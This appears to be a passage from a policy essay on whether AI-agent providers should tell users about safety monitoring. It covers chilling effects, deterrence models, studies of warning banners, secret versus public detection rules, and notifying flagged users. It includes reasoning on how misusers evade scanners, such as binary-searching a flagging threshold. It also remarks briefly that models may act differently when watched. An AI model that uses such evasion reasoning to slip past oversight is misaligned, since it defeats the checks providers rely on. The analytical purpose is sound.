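How people react to a limited promise of confidentiality depends on what they assumed before hearing it. A teenager may suspect that her doctor will talk to her parents if he hasn't said otherwise, so even a limited promise would reassure her. A user may assume that nobody reads her AI sessions, so the same promise would worry her by revealing that someone might. She would keep talking if told nothing, but only because she wrongly believed her sessions were private.

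The wording matters too. The doctor offered confidentiality and then explained its limits, but "We may review your sessions for safety" states only a limit. A provider could come closer to the doctor's statement by telling our user, if it were true, that staff read a session only when software flags it or she asks for help, and that reviewers open only the part of the log they need to check the problem. OpenAI could not truthfully have said this about ChatGPT agent, because its four listed reasons for human access to sessions included improving its models.

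The trial is also limited as evidence because the pupils heard an actor, had no real secret at stake, and reported intentions they might not have followed in a clinic. Even with a promise, more than half were unwilling to discuss sensitive subjects, so a provider should not expect a well-written notice to make people comfortable with an agent that reads their medical letters.

### Monitoring at work

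*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring employees improves their performance. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed, with a correlation of 0.11.

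Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached nearly the same results from 70 samples in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior*. They also found that monitored workers were slightly less satisfied with their jobs and slightly more likely to harm their employer, for example by wasting time on purpose. The two analyses draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

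These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for about 1 percent of the differences in stress between workers. Many of the studies are also surveys, and a company that monitors its staff closely may be stressful for other reasons. Still, the studies offer little support for expecting agent logs to make staff more productive.

*Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) tested whether monitoring can itself make people behave worse. The researchers surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and steal office supplies. Employers may monitor people because those people misbehave, so the researchers then ran an experiment with about 200 others. They told half the participants that software would watch them work, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The participants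 who expected monitoring cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues think that monitored people feel less responsible for their conduct because someone else has taken over the job of judging it. The effect was weaker when people felt that their employer treated them fairly. If this explanation is right, a user who knows that the provider scans for dangerous actions might pay less attention to an agent's requests for permission, assuming that somebody will stop the agent if anything goes wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents had already become less careful about such requests. Providers could reduce this risk by stating in the notice that the scan misses some dangerous actions and that users still have to check each request.

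The perceived purpose of monitoring also seems to matter. *The Impact of the Perceived Purpose of Electronic Performance Monitoring on an Array of Attitudinal Variables* (Wells, Moorman and Werner, 2007) found that employees judged monitoring to be fairer and were more satisfied with their jobs when they thought it was meant to help them improve rather than catch them out. Safety review has an advantage because it protects employees from planted instructions and stolen passwords, but employees have to believe that this is its purpose. If a manager mentions safety flags in one performance review, the whole team will probably start to see the scanner as a way to judge their work.

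Staff who know they are monitored might move sensitive tasks to agents on their personal accounts. The employer's log would show fewer flags, but company documents would pass through a service the employer can't supervise. An employer that promises to keep safety flags out of performance reviews, and keeps that promise, gives its staff less reason to do this.

Advance notice also makes monitoring seem fairer. *Watching the Detectives* (Hovorka-Mead, Ross and colleagues, 2002) studied students in seasonal jobs and found that those who had heard about monitoring beforehand considered it fairer than those who had not. Ravid and colleagues similarly found more positive attitudes where employers monitored openly and less intrusively, but the stress of being monitored was present regardless of how employers did it. Employers can therefore expect a notice to reduce resentment, but to reduce stress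 they probably have to monitor less.

### When a privacy notice lowers trust

*The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (Brough, Norton and colleagues, 2022) found in a field study and several online experiments that formal privacy notices reduced people's trust and their interest in buying. This happened even when a notice emphasised how well the company protected their data. The title refers to the glass screen that protects a shop's customers and staff but also makes people wonder how dangerous the neighbourhood is. Most of the managers surveyed expected a privacy notice to make customers feel more secure.

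The details are more useful to providers than the main result. The notices did not reduce people's interest in buying when they already had a reason to distrust the company, or when the company added words showing that it cared about its customers' interests. People also lost interest when the information was conspicuously missing.

An agent provider is in a similar position. When our user connects her mailbox, she knows that the agent will read her mail, but she may wonder who else will. A formal paragraph about "processing for security purposes" could alarm her without answering that question. The provider could instead say that it checks sessions partly to catch anyone who tries to hijack her agent, and that an employee may read a flagged session. This is more informative and explains how review benefits her.

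However, the same technique can mislead her. A notice that mentions hijackers but not suspended accounts or reports to the police would sound kinder and probably earn more trust. It would also hide the consequences she has most reason to care about.

### The OpenAI post of August 2025

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post mainly about ChatGPT users in emotional distress. The post also described how OpenAI handles threats of violence. A small trained team reads the conversations and can ban accounts, and the company may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police.

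News sites soon focused on this passage. Futurism ran a headline saying that OpenAI was scanning conversations and reporting content to the police, and many users reacted angrily online. Many were upset to learn that employees might read conversations the users had thought were private, though presumably few wanted the company to ignore a planned murder. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued that people's conversations with AI should be protected like conversations with a doctor or lawyer.

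OpenAI could fairly say it had never kept this secret, since its policies and help pages already mentioned human review and sharing data with the authorities. But the post was news to people who hadn't read those pages. A provider can therefore give notice years in advance and still surprise its users if it puts the notice where they don't look.

Users who learn about logging before they connect a mailbox can decide what to put in the log. Someone who finds out a year later can change only what she does next, and her sister's message may already be stored. She also has a new reason to doubt the company's other statements. The drop in Wikipedia reading after the Snowden leaks may partly reflect the shock of finding out late, so advance notice from a provider could well have a smaller effect.

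A provider could run an experiment to measure how knowing about monitoring changes what people do with agents. It could show some new users a clear notice about logging when they connect an account, show others its usual screen, and compare which tasks the two groups start, finish and abandon over the following months. This would be much better evidence than angry posts, which don't show how many people changed what they typed into ChatGPT, or for how long. The provider would need to count sensitive but lawful tasks separately, since a small overall change could hide a large drop in questions about health or debt. Publishing the result would let outsiders judge whether the harm to honest users is a good reason to tell them less about monitoring.

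Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent chilling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3 percent of users would give up some lawful tasks if notified in advance, and 10 percent would if a newspaper exposed secret review. Secrecy would then cause less chilling on average only if the chance of exposure were below 30 percent, though a full calculation would also need to consider how long each effect lasts. A large provider employs many people who know about its review process, and its secrets can come out through a leak, a lawsuit or a paragraph in a long post.

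### Being trusted and deserving trust

The research on notices mostly treats a loss of trust as a harm. The philosopher Onora O'Neill disagrees. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she argued that people should aim to place trust well, trusting those who deserve it and refusing to trust those who don't. A company's honesty, competence and reliability determine whether it deserves trust, and people can misjudge this when they decide whether to trust it.

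Suppose a user trusts the company completely because she wrongly believes that nobody can ever read her sessions. A clear notice will probably reduce her trust, and fewer people may connect their mailboxes that month. This is an improvement by O'Neill's standard, because her opinion of the company now fits what it does. If she instead believed that employees read customers' mail for fun, the same notice could correct that belief and make her more willing to use the agent.

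O'Neill's distinction also changes what counts as a harmful chilling effect. A user who gives up a lawful task because she overestimates the risk that someone will read her session loses something for no good reason, and better information could help her. If she understands the risk and dislikes it, giving up the task is a reasonable choice, and the provider can win her back only by changing its practice, for example by letting fewer people read flagged sessions or deleting the log once a reviewer has cleared her.

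O'Neill doubted that openness alone would produce well-placed trust, because an organisation can publish a lot of information that nobody can check. Users can't see OpenAI's record of staff access, so it doesn't solve this problem. A provider could give users something to check by publishing how many sessions its staff opened each year, why they opened them, and how often they found nothing wrong, with an outside auditor confirming the figures. If the numbers were high, users would have good reason to be more cautious.

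## Does disclosure deter misuse or help people escape detection?

Some dishonest users may drop a plan for fraud if they know that someone could check the agent's log, while others may carry on but take more care to avoid being flagged. Telling users that logs may be reviewed probably deters some casual misusers and gives careful criminals little information they hadn't already assumed. Explaining how the review works is riskier, though providers could safely publish more about their methods than OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages do.

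### A model of deterrence

Economists often treat a would-be offender as someone who compares a gain with a risk. She acts if

*g* > *p* × *F*

where *g* is what she gains from misusing the agent, *p* is the chance of detection that she believes in, and *F* is the penalty, such as a closed account or a prosecution. The provider's real detection rate doesn't appear in the formula. A scanner that nobody knows about can catch people, but it can't deter them.

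She may also be able to evade detection. Evasion takes time and trouble, equivalent to a loss of *e*, and lowers the chance of detection from *p* to *q*. Her expected loss is then *pF* if she acts openly and *qF* + *e* if she evades. She picks the option with the smaller expected loss, and acts only if her gain is larger than that loss.

The numbers in this example are invented, so only the pattern matters. Suppose 1,000 people are tempted to use an agent for fraud. The fraud is worth 10 to each of 900 casual misusers and 50 to each of 100 motivated ones. The penalty for being caught is 100. The provider catches 30 percent of those who act openly and 5 percent of those who try to evade detection.

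Under covert monitoring, everyone believes the chance of detection is 5 percent. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than even a casual misuser gains, so all 1,000 people misuse the agent, and nobody sees a reason to hide. The provider catches 300 and misses 700.

If the provider gives notice of existence, people learn the true chance of detection, and the expected penalty for acting openly rises to 30. Evasion reduces a misuser's payoff by 6, because people have to guess what the provider looks for, so an evader loses 5 + 6 = 11 in total. That exceeds the 10 a casual misuser would gain, so the 900 casual misusers stop. The motivated misusers still net 39 by evading, and the provider misses 95 of them.

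If users are told how the review works, they no longer have to guess how to avoid it, and evasion costs only 3. The total cost falls to 8, which makes fraud worthwhile again for the casual misusers. All 1,000 misusers then try to evade detection, and the provider misses 950 of them.

| Notice | 900 casual misusers | 100 motivated misusers | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Act openly, 630 undetected | Act openly, 70 undetected | 700 |
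| Existence | Stop | Evade, 95 undetected | 95 |
| Method | Evade, 855 undetected | Evade, 95 undetected | 950 |

Notice of existence looks like the clear winner, but it lets 25 more motivated misusers through than secrecy does, and they may be much more dangerous. If an undetected casual misuser does 1 unit of harm and an undetected motivated one does *h*, secrecy leads to less harm when

630 + 70*h* < 95*h*, or *h* > 25.2

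A ratio above 25 is quite possible, because someone who forges one doctor's letter does far less damage than a thief who breaks into four hundred mailboxes. The model therefore contains an argument for hiding safety review altogether.

But that argument works only if the most dangerous people are naive about monitoring. If the motivated misusers already assume that the provider keeps logs, they evade with or without a notice, and the provider misses 95 of them either way. Secrecy then only adds 630 casual misusers, which no value of *h* can offset. There seems to be no good evidence on what people who misuse agents believe about monitoring, but a careful fraudster is unlikely to be that naive, given the large providers' public statements.

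The figure of 25.2 also assumes that the provider stops everyone it catches before they do any damage. If it flags them only after the money has gone, they have done harm too. Total harm is then 900 + 100*h* under secrecy and 100*h* with notice of existence, so notice leads to less harm whatever *h* is. Catching people late still has some value, because the provider can close their accounts, which stops them until they open new ones.

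The result for notice of method depends heavily on how much effort evasion takes. Casual misusers start to evade when the effort falls below 5, so a drop from 6 to 3 brings all of them back, while a drop from 10 to 7 would bring back nobody. A better scanner can also offset the disclosure. If it caught 8 percent of evaders instead of 5, the risk and effort of evading would total 8 + 3 = 11 even with the method public. The casual misusers would stop again, and the provider would miss 92 people.

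Real notices are vaguer than the one in the example. "We may review sessions for safety" doesn't state a 30 percent chance of detection, so one reader may assume the chance is close to zero while another imagines a person watching every click. The model also leaves out honest users who give up lawful tasks. It still shows which facts would settle the question, the most important being whether people stop when they learn that someone is watching.

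### Warning intruders who have already broken in

Criminologists have tested this on honeypots, computers that exist only to attract attackers. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) describes two experiments at an American university. Each computer let an intruder in after a certain number of password attempts. Some then displayed a banner warning that unauthorised use could lead to prosecution, that the system recorded the intruder's actions, and that the evidence might go to the police.

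The first experiment recorded 1,058 break-ins on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. The banner shortened intruders' visits, though it shortened repeat visits less on computers with fast connections. It did not make intruders leave at once or come back less often.

A second trial used a blunter banner, which stated that the system was under continuous surveillance and recorded all activity. *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015), a summary from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, describes how Theodore Wilson, Maimon and two colleagues randomly assigned 660 computers to show the banner or not. Computers with the banner averaged 4.48 break-ins each and those without it averaged 4.44, so the banner had no effect on how often people broke in.

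The banner may have affected what intruders did once inside. An intruder can't do much damage without typing commands. Among computers where nobody had typed any during the first break-in, intruders typed commands during the second on 38 percent of those with the banner and 47 percent of those without it. Among computers where somebody had typed commands the first time, the figures were 67 percent with the banner and 63 percent without. This could mean that a warning makes hesitant intruders more hesitant and has no effect on the rest. But the comparison is less reliable than the random assignment suggests, because it groups computers by what intruders did after the banner first appeared, and the banner could have affected which computers ended up in each group.

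Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, found a similar split. The banner made intruders with limited control of a computer less likely to type commands for looking around or changing file permissions. Intruders with full control, who accounted for 415 of the 553 break-ins and could do the most harm, ignored it.

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates crime prevention programmes, reviewed all three studies and rated warning banners "Ineffective", though it accepted that they shortened visits slightly. That is a fair summary of the results, but they may be weak evidence of how people respond to warnings. Automated scripts carry out many break-ins of this kind, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter a script. Unexpected text can also disrupt a script that needs a particular reply, so a shorter visit doesn't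 prove that a person was deterred. If most of the intruders were scripts, the studies could have missed a real effect on the few people among them.

According to START, Maimon thought the findings applied to most computers but not to the networks of governments and banks, which attract more sophisticated hackers. Providers of AI agents probably want to deter those hackers most.

The timing of the banner matters too. Someone who has guessed his way past dozens of passwords has already committed a crime by the time he reads it. So has a thief who logs in to an agent with a stolen password, and a notice on the start screen will probably not deter him. A customer who is wondering whether to have her agent forge a doctor's letter hasn't done anything yet and can easily drop the idea.

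### Warning people before they act

Warnings seem to work much better on people like her. In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) built a working fitness website and placed a fake advertisement on it for pornography featuring women barely over 18. The material, which would have been legal, stood in for images of child abuse. The 419 people who clicked on the advertisement did not know they were in an experiment. Some went straight to the entrance page of the supposed pornography site, and the rest first saw one of four full-screen warnings.

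Between 38 and 52 percent of people turned back at the entrance when they saw a warning, compared with 27 percent when they didn't. The warning closest to a notice that logging exists was that the police may use IP addresses to track users, and it turned back about half. A warning that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest turned back slightly more, at 52 percent.

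Later trials by the same group had similar results. CrimeSolutions describes one with a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded sexual pictures of a woman. Sixty percent of unwarned visitors tried to enter, compared with 43 percent of those who first read that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues showed some visitors a threat and others a message about getting help. Three quarters of visitors who saw no message tried to enter the site, compared with 35 to 47 percent of those who saw one, and the threat worked best.

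CrimeSolutions rates these warnings "Effective", the opposite of its verdict on banners. The two verdicts are compatible because the website visitors were much more like the 900 casual misusers in the worked example than the 100 motivated ones. The researchers removed software bots from the data, so the visitors were people. They had come across an advertisement on a page about bodybuilding, and many were probably acting on impulse.

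The trials measured only whether people tried to enter the researchers' site, not whether they gave up altogether. A man who turned back could have found another site within a minute. Likewise, if a logging notice leads a fraudster to switch to a model on his own computer, the provider will see less misuse, but his victims will be no better off. Warnings about psychological harm also reduced attempts to enter, so some of the effect may come from any interruption that gives people time to think.

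In *The surprising power of a click requirement*, Epstein and Zankich (2022) asked 1,500 people whether they had done various things they shouldn't have. People admitted to less after a strong warning about how the site might use their answers than after a weak one, and less still if they had to click to continue. A warning in the usual style of a website's terms of service made no difference. A provider therefore can't expect much deterrence from a sentence on a help page, which is easy to overlook.

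A reminder could deter more misuse if the agent gave it when a customer asked for something prohibited. If a customer asks for a forged doctor's letter, for example, the agent could refuse and add that the company reviews sessions for fraud. Unlike a warning at every login, this would reach few people with innocent plans. The reminder would also reveal little about what the scanner detects, because customers could already guess that a provider might look for forgery requests.

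### Should the police announce where they are?

In the worked example, the provider announces that it monitors but keeps its method secret. The economist Edward Lazear studied a similar choice in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). He mainly asked whether schools should tell pupils exactly what an exam will cover, but he explained his answer with drivers and speed traps.

Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding on a watched mile is 100. If drivers know how many miles are watched but not which ones, the expected fine for speeding is 10 on every mile. A driver who gains 5 per mile from speeding will obey the limit along the whole road. If the police announced their positions, he would slow down for 10 miles and speed for the other 90, so keeping the positions secret deters more speeding.

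An expected fine of 10 doesn't deter a driver who gains 20 per mile from speeding, so he speeds everywhere if the police keep their positions secret. Announcing them works better, because he then slows down on the 10 watched miles. In Lazear's model, the police should therefore announce their positions when there are too few of them to deter people everywhere, and keep them secret when there are enough or when the fine is high.

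Even in the secret version, drivers know that the police are out there. Lazear's case for secrecy therefore supports telling people that they are monitored without telling them how. It does not support covert monitoring, in which drivers would believe that there were no police on the road.

The announcement could also help a provider whose reviewers can read only a few sessions. The provider might publicly promise that a person checks every flagged session involving dangerous viruses, and accept weaker deterrence of petty fraud. Announcing a subject is less risky than announcing where speed limits are enforced, because a driver can speed on a different stretch of road and arrive just as early, but someone who wants help with a virus can't get it by asking about something else.

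*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) explains why police sometimes concentrate on certain days or places, even when drivers are no worse then or there. Suppose drivers slow down only if the chance of a fine is at least 20 percent, and the police have only enough officers to make it 10 percent every day. If they spread the officers evenly, nobody slows down. If they use all the officers on half the days, chosen at random and announced in advance, everyone slows down on those days. Eeckhout and colleagues found support for the theory in Belgian police data on speeding.

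Software can scan every session, so a provider needs crackdowns less than a police force does. Human reviewers are scarcer, so the provider could announce extra human checks, for example on agents that file tax returns during tax season. But crackdowns work on speeding partly because drivers can't postpone their trips, so they would work less well on fraud that can wait until next month.

### How much of the method can be public?

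The hardest dispute is over whether to tell users how the monitoring works. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) quotes the law professor William Stuntz, who argued for secrecy in 2006. Stuntz thought that most criminals are "not too bright" and easy for the police to outwit, but that the most dangerous terrorists are clever, well motivated and will use any information they can get. He thought it was crazy to debate tactics in public while those terrorists listened.

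The opposing argument has a long history in computer security. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system. Only the key has to be secret, and the army can quickly replace a stolen key. Many security engineers now distrust any defence that stops working once people know how it works.

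The principle applies only partly to safety review. An enemy who knows everything about a good cipher except the key can do almost nothing to break it. A scanner has no such key and relies on differences between how honest and dishonest people behave, so dishonest people who know which differences it checks may be able to change their behavior. Spam filters and fraud checks have the same weakness, which is why their operators rarely publish the details.

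Kerckhoffs wanted military ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy captured them, but he didn't ask armies to publish them. A provider can follow this advice and still keep its rules secret, by assuming that they will leak one day and building a scanner that would still catch a reasonable number of people afterwards. Some parts of a scanner can work a little like a cipher's key. For instance, the provider can publish the general design but keep the thresholds secret and change them regularly.

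Random checks come closest to Kerckhoffs's ideal. If staff read one session in every 500 at random, a provider can announce this without helping anyone avoid detection, because nobody can predict which sessions staff will read. But in the worked example, a 1 in 500 chance gives an expected penalty of only 0.2, which would deter neither group. Most of the sessions read would also belong to honest people, who would lose some privacy so that the provider could be more open about its method.

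### Rules that still work when people know them

The computer science paper *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem of designing a rule for people who will read it and adapt as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. Contestant reads the rule and may change his features before Jury applies it, but every change takes money or effort. Jury wants to judge people by their original features, and Contestant wants to be accepted with as little money or effort as possible.

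In symbols, *h*(*x*) is now the correct verdict on a person with features *x*, *f* is the published rule, and Δ(*x*) is what the person turns himself into after reading it. Jury tries to maximise the probability that

*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))

Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance and will do so only if it costs less than 2.

Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with a school that notices children from homes with many books do well. Suppose it wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 50 more to secure a place. If the school publishes a minimum of 100, a family with 60 books buys another 40 and gets in. Publishing a minimum of 150 prevents this, because that family would need 90 more books, while a family with 100 can still qualify by buying 50. The school then admits exactly the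 children it wanted, even though everyone knows the rule.

Under the stricter minimum, the family with 100 books has to buy 50 more that it doesn't need, even though it deserved the place all along. A provider that published a flagging rule would also have to make it stricter, and honest users near the line would either change harmless habits or put up with more flags. The stricter minimum also works only because books cost money. If books were free, every family would meet any minimum, and the school would learn nothing by counting them.

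When the costs of adapting to a rule work like the price of books, Hardt and colleagues proved that a computer can learn a nearly optimal public rule from examples in a reasonable time. For costs in general, they proved that, under a standard assumption, a computer can't even get close to the optimum in a reasonable time. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier when spammers adapted only a little, and even when the researchers had misjudged the spammers' costs of adapting.

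The spam example suggests that providers should look for signals that misusers can't avoid without giving up the misuse. A spammer whose message exists to spread a malicious link can't remove the link without defeating his purpose, so the link stays a useful signal after publication. Signals that just happen to accompany misuse are much easier to evade once published.

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. But they accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well. Their own rule is close to the best available once people adapt to it, but a secret rule might do better while it stays secret.

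*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) compares secret and public algorithms in an economic model and finds that a firm gains by publishing its algorithm under a broad range of conditions, even though people game it. This is most plausible where people can respond by improving, as job applicants can by learning a skill the employer wants. It is less plausible for theft, where the only comparable improvement is to stop stealing.

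### When is secrecy justified?

Cofone and Strandburg think that companies and governments exaggerate the danger of people gaming a system. For any piece of information used as a signal, they ask how closely it tracks what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change it, and whether the decision will be wrong if they do. A shelf-stacker who learns that an employer prefers tall applicants can't make herself taller, so publishing the preference doesn't lead to gaming, though it lets her argue that short people are better at stocking low shelves. A borrower who learns that lenders reward prompt payment may start paying on time, which makes her a better risk.

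Safety review is a hard case for this argument. Cofone and Strandburg think that people seldom gain by avoiding detection by a system except in law enforcement, because elsewhere they usually want a decision from it, such as a loan or a job. Nobody wants to be flagged in a safety review, so a provider that publishes its rules is closer to the police than to a bank in how likely misusers are to adapt.

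But Cofone and Strandburg's more practical point still holds. Disclosure can be partial, and the part that helps people game a system is often small. Credit bureaus reveal which facts they use but not how much each one counts, so people can't easily tell which change would help their score. Naming some signals also reveals nothing new, since anyone can guess that a provider watches for stolen passwords.

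| What a provider could publish | Value to a misuser | Value to others |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of misuse it looks for | Low, since most are obvious | Outsiders can object if the list includes lawful behaviour |
| That staff read some sessions at random | Low, since nobody can predict which | Users learn that an unflagged session may also have a reader |
| How often its flags turn out to be wrong | Low, unless the figures are very detailed | Outsiders can judge whether the scanner is any good |
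| The signals, without weights | Depends on how cheaply he can change them | Honest users can avoid or explain a false flag |
| Exact thresholds | High | Useful mainly to honest users close to the line |

A provider can disclose the first three rows with little downside, but it has good reason to withhold the last. It should decide case by case whether to disclose the signals. The agent can read a notice too, and models may act differently when they believe someone is observing them.

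A provider has a stake in how these cases are decided. Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision-makers can use the threat of gaming to hide bias, careless design or a signal that never worked well. A weak signal is usually easier to game than a strong one, so the companies with the worst scanners can make the most convincing case for secrecy. Suppose a scanner flags our gym user because her agent searched for a reset code, and flags thousands of people like her every week. The provider could truthfully say that publishing the rule would help thieves, but keeping it secret would also spare the provider an embarrassing discussion of the false alarms.

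If a provider claims that its scanner's rule for detecting misuse must stay secret, it could let an independent auditor test that claim by examining the rule in confidence. The auditor could measure how often the rule is wrong and check whether a signal that is harder to fake would work as well. If one would, the provider should improve the scanner before asking anyone to accept the secrecy.

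## Should people be told that their own session was flagged?

An auditor can measure how often a secret rule is wrong, but only the provider can tell the gym user that it made a mistake about her. If she learned that her session had been flagged, she could point to the planted forum comment, change her password and ask the provider to delete the suspicion score. But if the provider also notified the thief with four hundred mailboxes, he could move the money and open new accounts.

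A provider that notifies people when their own session is flagged may have to decide whether to write to someone before it knows if they have done anything wrong. A general notice about logging avoids this problem because everyone receives it.

Most users whose sessions are flagged may be innocent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 10 million sessions contain a real plan for violence, and that a scanner flags 99 of these and one in every thousand of the others. Only 1 percent of the roughly 10,100 flagged sessions would be dangerous. If the provider notified every flagged user at once, it would alarm about 10,000 innocent people and warn 99 dangerous ones. Reviewers could clear most of the innocent users first, but if the provider then told those users nothing, they would never learn that a stranger had read their sessions.

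Notifying people quickly can also reveal what triggers a flag. Suppose a thief knows that some number of cancellations below 1,000 causes a flag. He could try 500, then 250 if the provider notifies him or 750 if it doesn't, and find the exact number in about ten attempts. If each notice came 90 days late, ten attempts in a row would take almost two and a half years, although he could speed this up by testing many accounts at once. If the provider immediately closes a flagged account, he learns the same thing as he would from a notice.

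### The account OpenAI closed in June 2025

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the shooter's activity, and staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed her account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed, and gave that to the police too.

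O'Leary also said that OpenAI had changed its rules and may now refer a user to the police even if she never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, the company would have reported the account it closed in June 2025.

How OpenAI reached its original decision is in dispute. According to Mother Jones (2026), some employees debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold. In September, people present at the shooting filed 30 complaints alleging that OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the Canadian police and that the public relations team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and said that the head of that team was not involved in the decision. British Columbia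 has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable.

More evidence may soon be public, because a California judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT in early December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Until people can read them, it is hard to judge how clear the warning signs were in June 2025. No one knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

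It is undisputed that OpenAI closed the account without contacting the police. That alerted the user and nobody else, whereas rules against warning suspects are meant to keep the suspect unaware while the authorities are informed.

### What a ban tells the user

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that most bans for violence stay between OpenAI and the user, "making clear they have crossed a line". The sign-in message described in OpenAI's help page *Oops you do not have an account because it has been deleted* is less clear. Someone who tries to sign in to a closed account learns that it "has been deleted or deactivated", which doesn't establish who closed it. The page tells users to look for an email from the company.

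OpenAI doesn't promise that this email will be specific. According to its *Transparency & content moderation* page, updated in May 2026, OpenAI "may" give users the details and reasons when it acts against them. Users can appeal whether or not they get an explanation. Another help page lists general grounds for closing an account, from violence and spam to a failed identity check. O'Leary's letter doesn't include what OpenAI told the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025, so it's unclear whether the shooter knew exactly why she lost her account.

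The families allege in their lawsuits that OpenAI told banned users how to return. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* quotes the customer service text they rely on, which suggests signing up immediately with a different email address. OpenAI's *Can you reactivate my deleted account* gives very similar advice, but to people who deleted their own accounts. A later version, *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion*, distinguishes those people from users whose accounts OpenAI closed. There is no public evidence that the shooter read either page, and few people need instructions to open a second account.

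Vague messages cause a different problem for innocent users. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, rvarella complained that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation. A reply acknowledged that a known fault had closed some accounts by mistake. A user who doesn't know which session led to the ban can only say that she did nothing wrong, which a guilty user would say too. A vague ban therefore gives her little she can use in an appeal, even though a dangerous user can still learn from it that he should use another account.

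### "Diary" entries in Florida

When sheriff's deputies came to her home in autumn 2026, a Florida woman learned that Anthropic had read her conversation with Claude. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest report. On 26 September she allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the statements, human reviewers read them, and the company reported them to the police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony. The charge does not establish her guilt, and there is little public evidence about her intentions.

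The sheriff says the user later explained that she uses AI like a "diary". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, infers that she didn't realise employees could read her chats. That is plausible, but the sheriff is the only source for the remark, and people sometimes write things in anger even when they know somebody could read them.

Anthropic's privacy policy already allowed the company to give personal data to the police to prevent serious harm. The current version had taken effect 16 days before the first message. A clearer general notice might have led her to write in a paper notebook instead. That would have spared her an arrest if she was only venting, but nobody would have known if she meant it.

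Telling her about her own case would have been much harder to justify at that moment. If Anthropic had asked her what she meant, she could have said it was a diary entry, but so could someone planning an attack. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar case in San Francisco, where a man allegedly told Claude in August that he had bought a rifle and wanted to kill Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic closed his account and informed the police. He told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested him. A provider can't verify an explanation like that from a chat log, but the police can visit the person and find out whether there is a gun.

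A suspect's explanation is more useful later, when somebody can check it against the full record. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

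With an agent, a partial record could mislead investigators even more. Suppose our user's agent searches her mailbox for gym receipts and opens a death threat from a former partner. The log of her session now contains a threat, but she is its target. A reviewer should notice this, but the police may suspect her of writing it if the provider sends them an extract without the surrounding entries. She could correct the mistake quickly if she knew about it.

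### How often do providers go to the police?

OpenAI said in a post on 30 October 2026 that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". Rijo points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no figure for an earlier quarter, and no count of arrests or charges. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether 200 is high or low, or how many of the people turned out to be harmless.

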